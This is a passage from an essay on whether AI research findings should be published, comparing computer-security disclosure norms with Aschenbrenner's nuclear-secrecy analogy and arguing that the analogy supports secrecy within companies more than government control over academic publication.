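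In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed too many of their ideas about publication from computer security. When someone reveals a flaw in a program, the developer can often fix it for every user, so disclosure tends to help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this might not be true of AI research, because some misuse exploits weaknesses in people and institutions that a software update can't fix.

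The lattice case fits the computer security model fairly well. Defenders could act on the papers by combining lattices with other methods, and criminals could not use the attack in the meantime. A paper on how to train a model to be better at cyberattacks would fit less well. Defenders could use the method to look for flaws in their own systems, but they would have to fix each one, and an attacker would need to find only one they had missed.

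Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, preferred a nuclear comparison in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He described how the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German scientists wrongly ruled graphite out and relied on heavy water, which was much harder to get. Aschenbrenner argued that AI laboratories should guard their training methods just as carefully, because a few important ideas could save a rival years of work.

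His example depends on a secret that few people knew and that rivals did not discover for themselves. AI companies can perhaps keep a training method secret for a few months, but employees change jobs and other laboratories work on the same problems. Fermi also withheld the result voluntarily. The example is therefore a better argument for secrecy within companies, which many already practise, than for giving the government power over what professors publish.
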